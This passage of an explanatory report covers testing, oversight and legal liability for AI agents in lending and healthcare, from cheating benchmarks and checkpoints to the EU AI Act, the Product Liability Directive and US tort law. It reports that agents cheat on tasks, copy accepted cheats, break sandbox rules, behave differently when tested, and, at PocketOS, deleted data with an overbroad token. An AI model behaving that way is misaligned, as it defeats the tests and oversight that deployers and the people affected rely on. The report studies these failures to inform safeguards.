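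A bank that relies on published tests of the model inside its agent at least has to find results for the exact model it uses, because models now differ so much. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, including the one with the shared store of software files, and repeats the scenarios because results vary between runs.

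OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, Faisal reports. A bank that replaced Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 3.8 Flash would keep the same supplier but be using an agent that cheated about eight times as often in these tests.

A low score is reassuring but is only weak evidence of how a model would behave in lending. Repeats of one scenario are not independent trials, so for some purposes the sample size is 25. Even if a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it could be prone to cheating in up to 11 per cent of all such scenarios. Gray Swan also did not design its scenarios to represent loan applications.

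Rankings also depend on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on Gray Swan's tracker than any Claude model, but in Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied cheats that had been accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Vaid tested older OpenAI models, which may explain the difference. But Vaid also cites another group's experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A bank can use published rates to decide which models to try first, but it still has to test its own agent.

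### What to test again after a change

An agent rarely stays the same after passing its tests. When its owner rewrites the instructions, adds a tool or switches to a newer model, the owner has to decide how much of the earlier test evidence still applies. Zhao and colleagues offer a method for deciding this that starts from the records the agent has already produced.

Suppose the bank wants to add a checkpoint that scores each of the agent's actions for risk and blocks the riskiest. The bank first writes down what it is changing and how much harm it will accept. It then checks each recorded run for the first point where the new checkpoint would have changed the run. Some runs have no such point, so their recorded outcomes still hold.

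In other runs, the checkpoint would have ended the agent's work. The bank can't tell from the record what would have happened next, so it states in advance how it will count a stopped run, perhaps as a failed task that causes no further harm. Anything harmful the agent did before the stop still counts.

Runs are difficult to test when the checkpoint refuses an action and lets the agent try something else, because old records don't include what the agent does after a refusal. The bank has to restore a saved copy of the system from just before the refused action and rerun the agent from there.

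Zhao and colleagues tried this on 7,200 recorded runs of a software agent in a sandbox. They considered two checkpoints of the difficult kind and would approve a checkpoint only if the agent broke the sandbox's rules in at most 25 per cent of runs and completed at least 37 per cent of its tasks. From the records alone, the violation rate could be anywhere from 24.4 to 34.5 per cent with the first checkpoint and from 10.0 to 45.1 per cent with the second, so they could not decide on either. Rerunning only the blocked runs gave estimates of 27.9 and 15.8 per cent. The true rates in live runs were 28.8 and 16.5 per cent, so the method was correct to reject the first checkpoint and approve the second. With the records already in hand, it took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions.

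Counting every refusal as the end of the run would have missed violations by agents that tried again and then broke the rules. It would have given the rejected checkpoint a violation rate of 24.45 per cent, just under the limit.

The method also depends on what the records contain. In a separate set of 300 runs with a checkpoint that simply stopped the agent, the researchers could certify a violation rate of at most 6.4 per cent when the records included the timing of each violation. Without the timing, that limit rose to 15.9 per cent, because they couldn't tell whether a violation came before or after the stop. A bank therefore has to decide what to record before it knows which changes it will want to make.

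When an agent's model is replaced, the old test scenarios remain useful, but the old results don't apply to the new model. Zhao and colleagues ran a new model on 99 recorded tasks, and it reproduced none of the recorded runs, while the old model reproduced all of them under the same conditions.

Seemingly harmless changes to an agent's instructions can greatly affect its behaviour. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading an added sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty team record and no such sentence. Kouremetis found that stern warnings against cheating cut the average rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but raised the rate in four of the 22 models.

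A new tool usually comes with a description that the agent reads before it starts, so the tool can affect the whole run even if the agent never uses it. The table is a rough guide to what a bank should do in each case.

| Change | What the old records still establish | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint that stops the agent | The outcome of every run, if the records include the timing of harm | Usually nothing |
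| A checkpoint that refuses an action and allows another try | The outcome of runs with no refusal | The refused runs, from saved copies |
| New instructions or a new tool | Very little | The whole scenario suite |
| A new model | Almost nothing about its behaviour | The whole scenario suite |

The first two rows assume that nobody tells the agent about the checkpoint, since an agent told about it may act differently from the start. They also assume that nothing else has changed, so the bank should ask the provider for a fixed version of the model, or at least notice of updates. The evidence for the method is still narrow, because the agents in these experiments used models from one family and were not trying to evade oversight.

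### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates digital industries, published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers any organisation that deploys agents, while the MAS guidelines apply only to financial firms. Before releasing an agent, organisations following the framework should choose suitable uses for it and limit its tools, data and independence. They should also define when a human must approve an action, and give users enough information and training to use the agent responsibly.

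It advises testers to check the agent's final answer and also whether the agent completes the whole task, follows the organisation's policies and uses its tools correctly. They should repeat the tests, vary the data, and examine agents alone and together. After that, the organisation should release the agent gradually and keep monitoring it.

An organisation that followed this advice would probably have found the PocketOS token, because it would have had to determine what the agent could access. But the framework sets no pass mark, so a company can run every recommended test, get poor results and still release the agent.

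The Singapore Consensus, which scientists from several countries first agreed in 2025, is an agenda for AI safety research and doesn't set conditions for releasing a product. The first edition divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. Better methods for assessing risks would help with the problems described here, since nobody yet has a reliable way to stop a model recognising a test.

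### Should an agent earn authority like an apprentice?

Tests of an agent are incomplete, just like an apprentice electrician's exam. Employers supervise apprentices before letting them wire a house alone, and allow more independence as their good work accumulates. Staged authority, such as Utah's three phases, applies the same approach to agents.

Comparing an agent to an apprentice is useful, but it makes the agent seem more trustworthy than it is. An apprentice who has done good work for a year is the same person the next day, while an agent may be running on a different model. A faulty agent can also repeat a mistake in a thousand applications in one morning, whereas an apprentice works in one house at a time. An agent's record should therefore apply only to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. If the bank changes one of them, the agent should lose some of its independence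 until the new combination passes the relevant tests.

A more basic objection is that an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held accountable. A slide attributed to a 1979 IBM training course reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. A careless electrician can lose a licence and has to face the customer whose kitchen caught fire, whereas the PocketOS agent listed everything it had done wrong but faced no such consequences.

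We can rely on lifts and car brakes because a manufacturer or an inspector answers for them. But brakes don't judge people. When an agent refuses the baker a loan, the baker is owed an explanation from someone who understands the decision and can reverse it, even if the agent has already produced a fluent one.

Agents can therefore still be given authority despite the objection, but a person has to answer for each grant of it. That person needs to know what the agent can do and have the power to suspend it. At PocketOS, Crane had to answer to the rental firms, but he had not known that the token could delete anything.

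## The European Union's AI Act and Product Liability Directive

If an agent cannot be held responsible for its decisions, the law has to determine which people and companies are. The European Union's two main laws for this are the AI Act and a new Product Liability Directive. The AI Act, a regulation from 2024, sets requirements that companies must meet before they use AI for certain decisions, including many loan decisions. The directive determines who pays when a defective product, including software, injures someone. It does not compensate an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan.

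### Which decisions count as high-risk

The AI Act classifies most systems by their purpose. Its main list of "high-risk" uses, *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), includes judging individuals' creditworthiness, screening job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. It also includes granting, cutting or reclaiming essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, on behalf of a public authority. Other entries cover education, policing, asylum and the courts.

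The credit entry applies only to "natural persons", so it should cover a baker who trades as an individual but not a bakery that is a limited company, even if the agent misreads the same bank statement in both cases. A tool like nH Predict would count if it determined eligibility on behalf of a public authority, but the health insurance entry doesn't mention refusing to pay for care. Reclaiming public benefits, as MiDAS did, is on the list, but the Act probably wouldn't cover MiDAS because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote.

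A provider can also claim an exemption for a listed system that does not materially influence decisions. Systems that profile individuals can never qualify, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Commission gives the example of a recruitment tool that does not qualify because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. By that reasoning, Workday's grades would be unlikely to qualify. A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasons before launch, and regulators can ask to see them.

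Medical agents mostly come under a separate rule. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems*, AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Many medical devices need such an assessment. The boundaries are still unsettled, and the Commission published draft guidelines on them in May 2026, according to the law firm William Fry.

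### What must exist before launch

*Article 9* of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a documented process for managing risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Before launch, the provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

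Setting the threshold before testing makes it harder to excuse a poor result, but the Act doesn't specify a number. The provider of the baker's agent might require a misreading rate below 1 in 1,000 applications. Showing this would take about 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, compared with only 150 for a threshold of 1 in 50. A regulator could argue that 1 in 50 is too lax for lending, but would have no official figure to cite. A threshold for wrongful refusals would be even harder to test because of selective labels.

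The acceptable remaining risk resembles a risk appetite, except that the provider sets it rather than the bank's board. The bank may want a stricter limit, so it should ask how much risk the provider accepted.

Providers must also examine their training and test data for biases that could harm health, infringe fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio. Some of these checks need ethnic or health data, which EU privacy law restricts. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, widened the permission to use such data. Deployers may now use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if other data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The permission doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

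The AI Act's human oversight rules require the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign competent people to do so. The rules do not require a person to approve each decision about a loan or job. A bank could let its agent refuse loan applications automatically while a loan officer watches for problems, although other laws may restrict this.

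Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect and what harm it might do to those groups. They must also explain their human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to check individuals' credit or to price life and health insurance.

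The baker's bank would therefore need to do an assessment and send the results to a regulator, though it wouldn't have to wait for approval. A private hotel chain that screens job applicants would not need an assessment. That is a strange omission, since employers rarely learn which applicants they wrongly rejected.

### Providers mostly check themselves

For most uses on the main list, including lending and hiring, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are currently the only systems on that list for which the European Union requires outside assessors. Assessors also examine AI in regulated products where product law calls for it. The omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in its code for assessors' areas of expertise, but an agent that decides loans does not need an outside assessment for that reason alone.

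The practical case for self-assessment is that outside assessors are scarce, the provider knows its system best, and regulators can inspect systems later and impose fines. But this arrangement works well only if somebody notices the failures, and New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that complaints won't reveal many.

A bank that builds its own lending agent is both provider and deployer, so it must carry out both roles' checks itself. It can also become the provider by turning a general-purpose agent into a lending agent. The company that built the original agent must then give the bank documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms could be enough to specify this. Component suppliers must still agree in writing what information they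 will provide.

### The omnibus moved the dates

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Companies would otherwise have had to comply with rules whose details did not exist, but the delay also leaves applicants without the protections for another sixteen months.

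Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches an agent in November 2027 could keep using it under the old rules, and the provider could keep selling the same system to other banks. Replacing the language model inside the agent ought to count as a significant change, but companies have a reason to argue otherwise. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

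### An injured patient sues

Suppose a provider launches an AI agent in January 2027, and a clinic in Belgium uses it to renew prescriptions. In March 2028 the agent renews a blood thinner at full dose for a patient whose latest blood test shows failing kidneys. She bleeds heavily and spends three weeks in hospital.

Claimants can use the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) for products that first reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products launched "after 9 December" and the old directive covered those launched before that date, so neither would have covered products launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the 9 to an 8. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law.

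The 1985 directive did not mention software. The new one makes software a product whether it runs on a clinic's own computers or over the internet, and it treats AI providers as manufacturers. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for physical harm even if it was not at fault, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. A clinic that builds an agent for its own use is liable in the same way, even though nobody sold the agent, which might be an obstacle to a patient's claim elsewhere.

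The patient could also sue the maker of the language model if the defect was in the model. If both companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from either. If the provider is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or its authorised representative.

The patient must prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. That test is hard to apply to an agent that sometimes errs, but less than doctors do. The provider could argue that the public was entitled to expect no better than a doctor. The patient could reply that people expect software with a kidney result on file to use it. Her reply seems strong here, but would be weaker if competent doctors disagreed about the dose.

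According to the Product Liability Directive's recitals, which explain the reasoning behind its rules, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

### Getting the evidence

The patient probably can't tell whether the agent missed the blood test, misread it or never received it. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the case, in a form she can understand if necessary. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. The recitals also mention legal privilege, which kept Workday's bias tests from the claimants. The Directive's disclosure rules don't cover third parties, so if the clinic holds the logs and isn't a defendant, she has to rely on national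 law to get them.

The court must presume that the agent was defective if:

- the provider fails to disclose the evidence it should have disclosed;
- the agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use.

The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions. An agent without legally required logs would break a safety rule, so the AI Act can help people claim compensation as well as prevent harm. Postponing the Act therefore also weakens claims. In March 2028 the patient cannot rely on the Act's duties for medical devices, which start that August, although existing medical device rules may help her.

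If a claimant shows that a product was defective and that her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

A broader presumption applies when, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link. She then has to show only that the defect or link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. Suppose her expert thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent ignored the blood test. That could not be enough where national law usually requires a high degree of probability, but it might well count as "likely", which the Directive does not define.

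Another person's mistake, such as a doctor approving the renewal without properly checking it, doesn't reduce the provider's liability to the patient. The patient's own carelessness can reduce it, for example if she hid the blood test. A contract cannot limit the claim, so a clause like Doctronic's $200 cap would have no effect on it.

### A defect that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a provider can't rely on its own ignorance or small testing budget. A fault that appears in 1 renewal in 10,000 is discoverable, even though finding it may take expensive testing.

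The defence matters more for a fault that no known test could reveal, such as one that disappears whenever the model detects a test. An unknown risk is different from a known risk that nobody can detect in a particular case. In 2001 the High Court in London applied the old directive to blood transfusions that had infected more than 100 people with hepatitis C. Suppliers knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they could not test for it in a particular bag. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known.

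On that reasoning, a provider could not use the defence just because no test would have identified the one patient in 100,000 whom its agent would harm. Researchers already know that language models make confident errors and can behave differently when tested, so the provider would have to point to a kind of failure that science had not recognised. But courts in the EU don't have to follow the English judgment, and a provider could argue that the Directive refers to discovering the defect, not to knowing that such defects exist.

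The defence also gets harder to use over time. A provider that can still update its agent keeps control of it after launch, and the recitals apply the knowledge test to the whole period of control. If researchers publish a test in 2027 that would expose the fault, the provider of the Belgian agent probably cannot rely on what was known at launch.

Making companies pay for undiscoverable defects might discourage them from developing useful products, since they cannot take precautions against defects they cannot discover. But without such a rule, the injured patient bears the loss, and she could not have taken precautions either. The Directive partly leaves it to national governments to decide whether companies can use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Governments can keep existing laws that exclude this defence, such as those Finland and Luxembourg had under the old directive,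 or exclude it for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies that.

### Three years, ten years and twenty-five

The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. If she first learns in 2030 that the agent ignored her blood test, the three years start then. This is far more generous to people who discover errors late than the six-month deadline Michigan applied to Grant Bauserman.

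The Product Liability Directive also sets a ten-year limit on claims, which starts when the product first reaches the market, not when it injures someone. If an agent launches in January 2027, claims expire in January 2037, so someone it injures in March 2036 has only ten months to sue. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does, because the law treats the result as a new product.

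For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years, which here means January 2052. This would help a patient if the wrong medicine slowly damaged her liver. It would not help someone who bled in 2028 and discovered in 2038 that an agent was to blame, because her injury appeared at once and the extension does not cover delays in discovering the cause.

### The baker gets nothing from the Directive

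A bank in Germany might wrongly refuse the baker a €40,000 loan because its agent misread a scanned 8 as a 3. The baker would then keep the old oven and lose a year's profit from the extra bread a new one would have made. The bank's agent may be as faulty as the clinic's, and the evidence against it may be better, but the Directive compensates only for death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. Purely economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own.

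The same limits would exclude PocketOS because its data were for business use. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. The Directive won't change that because it does not cover lost money.

A defensible reason for the exclusion is that economic losses spread. When a baker is refused a loan, the oven maker can also lose a sale and the baker's assistant a job, so manufacturers of AI systems could face claims with no clear limit. But this is a better argument against compensating the oven maker than against compensating the baker, whose loss follows directly from the decision.

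The Directive leaves other legal claims intact, and EU data protection law offers the baker the most practical one. A person can generally demand human review of a significant decision that software made alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself count as such a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A lender therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by adding a loan officer who almost always follows the score. The baker can also ask for a meaningful explanation, which might reveal the misread figure. Human review could correct the mistake within weeks, which may help the baker more than a lawsuit would.

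To get compensation under data protection law, the baker must prove that a breach caused actual damage. The bank then has to show that it was not responsible for the breach. The hard part for the baker is proving that the bank would have granted the loan if the agent had read the statement correctly.

Discrimination law helps if the agent disadvantages people because of a trait such as ethnic origin, but misreading a single digit is not discrimination. Whether a negligence claim would succeed depends on the country. Compensation for purely economic loss is often unavailable under German law and easier to get under French law. National law also sets the deadlines for these claims, so the baker cannot rely on the Directive's three-year period.

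Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the baker will also have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the refusal. A regulator can fine a provider or bank that breaks the Act, but the fine doesn't go to the baker.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made claims like the baker's easier. It would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and order AI providers to disclose evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The baker would still have had to prove fault. But if the bank had breached a duty to test the agent on scanned documents, the court might have presumed that the breach caused the misreading. The proposal would not have entitled claimants to compensation for economic losses that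 German law otherwise excludes.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* agrees that its position in Europe was always precarious. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025, when the notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

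The European Parliament's internal market committee considered the law premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Waiting to see how the AI Act and the new product rules worked before adding another law made some sense. That argument now justifies a longer wait than it did then, because the omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Countries can differ in how they put a directive into national law, but without one, the baker's claim depends entirely on national rules, which already differ. Fragmentation is a better argument for a regulation that applies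 directly everywhere than for having no common rule.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate, including over harm during tests before an agent goes on sale. The Product Liability Directive has a gap here, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach.

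By late October, lawmakers were split over whether to revive AI liability rules. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). This is a poor example because the Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers. A new law is needed most for people like the baker, who lose money or an opportunity to a faulty decision but suffer no physical harm.

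## The American debate: negligence, strict liability and proposed laws

The baker would not do much better in the United States than under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Congress has passed nothing like the AI Act, and liability for an agent's errors depends mostly on state law that judges developed for people and ordinary products. American lawyers disagree about whether that law needs small changes or a new rule for AI. The hardest cases are errors that no test could have revealed and those that nobody discovers for years.

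### When no adequate test existed

Negligence depends on whether a firm took reasonable care, so a bank is not negligent just because it failed to run a test that nobody had invented. Suppose its lending agent misreads figures only in statements from one rare type of scanner, and no known test would have exposed the fault. A baker harmed by the error cannot win by arguing that the bank's testing was inadequate.

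The baker can still argue that the bank should not have let the agent refuse loans on its own when the bank couldn't properly test it. The bank could have had officers re-examine a random sample of refusals, or started the agent on a few hundred applications. On this argument, the lack of a good test counts against the bank because it was a reason to give the agent less authority.

It is not a complete defence for the bank that every other bank did the same. In 1932 a federal appeals court in New York held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, which would have picked up the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

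Causation is harder for the baker. If the bank should have re-examined 5 per cent of refusals, there was only a 1 in 20 chance that an officer would have picked the baker's file. So the baker has to show that the sample would have exposed the fault in other people's files early enough for the bank to fix it. Herbosch compares such problems to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient, and argues that courts already know how to handle them. Many American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, though courts have rarely extended this beyond medicine.

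### The Hand formula

The usual way to work out how much care is reasonable comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the size of the harm. If a precaution only makes the accident less likely, the right comparison is between its cost and the harm it would prevent.

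In an invented example, a firm's agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 0.5 per cent are wrong, and each wrong decision does $20,000 of harm. The total is

100,000 × 0.005 × $20,000 = $10 million a year.

A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would halve the errors and so prevent $5 million of harm. Under the Hand formula, the firm is negligent if it doesn't buy the safeguard.

But the firm knows only about errors that somebody has discovered. If 1 in 10 is discovered, its records show 50 errors and $1 million of harm, and the safeguard appears to save $500,000 at a cost of $2 million. Applying the formula to those records, the firm would wrongly conclude that it could reasonably omit the safeguard, and so would a judge who relied on them.

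Testing before launch may not settle the question either. If the agent makes no errors in 300 independent test cases, the firm can rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent. The agent might therefore cause anywhere from no harm to $20 million of harm a year, and the firm can't use the formula to decide whether to spend $2 million.

The better argument for a claimant is that the firm should have discovered the fault. The safeguard is worth buying if the error rate is above 0.2 per cent. Suppose the firm re-examined 5,000 random decisions, at $50 each, and found 25 errors. The true rate would probably be between 0.3 and 0.7 per cent, which is enough to justify the safeguard. The review would cost $250,000. Finding the fault and buying the safeguard would leave society $3 million better off in the first year alone, so the review is worth its cost even if the chance of finding such a fault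 is only 1 in 10. A review can detect errors that a second reader would recognise, such as a misread figure, but it can't establish whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

### Why late discovery makes errors cheap

So far the question has been what the firm ought to do. What it has a financial reason to do is different. Suppose victims discover 10 per cent of the errors, and the firm pays them five years later. It will pay $1 million, and if money earns 8 per cent a year, it needs to set aside only

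$1,000,000 ÷ 1.08⁵ ≈ $680,000

today. The agent does $10 million of harm and costs the firm $0.68 million. The $2 million safeguard still saves society $5 million, but it saves the firm only $0.34 million, so a firm that cares only about profit won't buy it.

Strict liability does not change this, because the calculation already assumes that the firm pays everyone who discovers an error, without proof of carelessness. It would help if it persuaded more victims to sue, but it would not help the 90 per cent who don't know they are victims.

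Negligence does no better. A firm that bought the safeguard might escape liability altogether because it would have taken reasonable care, but that would save it only $0.68 million, much less than $2 million.

Economists' standard remedy is to divide the damages by the chance that the firm has to pay, which here means multiplying them by ten. Adding interest then makes up for the delay.

| What the firm pays for each discovered error | Expected cost today | What the safeguard saves the firm |
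|---|---|---|
| The harm | $0.68 million | $0.34 million |
| Ten times the harm | $6.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Ten times the harm, plus five years' interest at 8 per cent | $10 million | $5 million |

Multiplying by ten is enough to make the firm buy this safeguard. It would not be enough for a $4 million safeguard, though that would also be worth buying. Adding interest makes the firm's incentive match the harm exactly.

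Courts would struggle to apply this remedy. American courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, but *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that the decision can depend on the defendant's intent. Most states require something like malice or recklessness, and a firm whose software had an undetected fault may have shown neither.

The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Multiplying damages by ten stays just below that limit, because it adds nine times the compensation. If victims discovered only 5 per cent of errors, the right multiple would be twenty, which would almost certainly be too high. In 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, yet the only reason to multiply damages is to account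 for the harm to those people.

A legislature has more freedom, and federal antitrust law already gives successful claimants three times their losses. But the legislature would still need to estimate how many errors go undiscovered, and the other nine victims would still get nothing.

If victims discovered more errors, the firm would have a stronger incentive to prevent them, and victims would be better off. If they discovered 59 per cent of errors and the firm paid damages five years later, ordinary damages would be enough to make it buy the $2 million safeguard. Victims would need to discover only 40 per cent if the firm had to pay at once.

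### Strict liability and disasters nobody can pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the most prominent advocate of strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already applies strict liability to such activities because they are unusual and remain dangerous even when people take precautions.

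Strict liability has the advantage that nobody has to prove *P* in court. The firm pays for the harm it causes, so it has reason to estimate the risk itself, and it usually has the best information. It also has to consider whether to use the agent at all. Under negligence, as Herbosch points out, a firm may have no reason to limit how much it engages in a risky activity. A bank that takes reasonable care with each decision pays nothing for the remaining errors, however many decisions its agent makes.

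A second argument concerns fairness. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a theory that people should be strictly liable when they impose much more risk on others than others impose on them. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but a patient whose prescription an AI agent renews poses no comparable danger to the company that built the agent.

Even strict liability deters too little when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A firm with $50 billion that causes a $5 trillion disaster can pay only 1 per cent of the damage, so it has little financial reason to prevent the other 99 per cent. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses Weil's proposal to let people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic", with punitive damages that would charge the company for the larger risk it took.

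Suppose a company's agent manages power stations, and a fault in it has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company could never pay for the disaster. The same fault also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a brief local blackout. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages after a local blackout, the company's expected bill would rise by $1 million a year, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

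The objection is that somebody has to estimate the 1 in 1 million chance of disaster. Such a disaster has never happened, so lawyers would argue over guesses, and a jury that guessed 1 in 10,000 would set damages a hundred times too high. The scheme also works only if a small accident happens before a large one.

Weil's argument fits the builders of the most powerful models better than it fits a bank. Wrongful loan refusals do great harm in total, but each does only a little, and lending is a common activity. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that liability is well suited to AI because its harms are likely to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and companies. That is plausible for a blackout, but the baker who was refused a loan can't trace the refusal to a misread 8.

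Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks it is too early to rely on tort law, which includes negligence and strict liability, because standards for AI are still forming. He also fears that differing state rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that blocking state rules would remove new forms of accountability without replacing them. Frazier's concern about small developers is reasonable, but waiting for standards to form is a poor plan where feedback is slow, because firms learn little about careful practice until errors come to light.

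### Repairing the existing law

Herbosch argues that AI doesn't need a new legal regime and isn't too unpredictable for ordinary law. The article favours strict liability over negligence for most harm to people who never chose to rely on an agent. A patient whose doctor uses an agent to read scans can't guard against its errors, so leaving the loss with the patient encourages nobody to be more careful.

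Herbosch makes an exception for the deployer, in this case the doctor. The patient could sue both the developer and the doctor, but the doctor would be judged by a flexible standard, owing more care the more the developer has explained about the agent's limits. Developers therefore have a reason to disclose weaknesses, because doing so moves some of the responsibility to the customer.

Herbosch would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under American law, a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, however careful it was. For a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Herbosch's classification could spare an injured patient having to explain how to build a better model. But somebody still has to decide how much training data is adequate, and that decision is likely to bring back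 an argument about what was reasonable.

The argument against making developers pay for all the harm their agents cause is that the agents also benefit people who never pay for them. For example, an agent that misreads one scan may provide data that improves the reading of many later scans. A developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may not build the agent. Herbosch suggests that society could bear part of the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies.

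The flexible standard for deployers has a weakness when errors are hard to see. If a bank's duty grows with its knowledge, the bank is less exposed to liability when it doesn't know how often its agent is wrong. A court could remove this incentive by judging the bank on what it would have learned from a cheap review of randomly chosen decisions.

### Treating the agent as an employee

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that a company should be responsible for its AI agents as it is for its employees. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility for mistakes by replacing its staff with software.

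Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a discount later. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. But the tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care, so the case doesn't establish that a chatbot counts as an employee.

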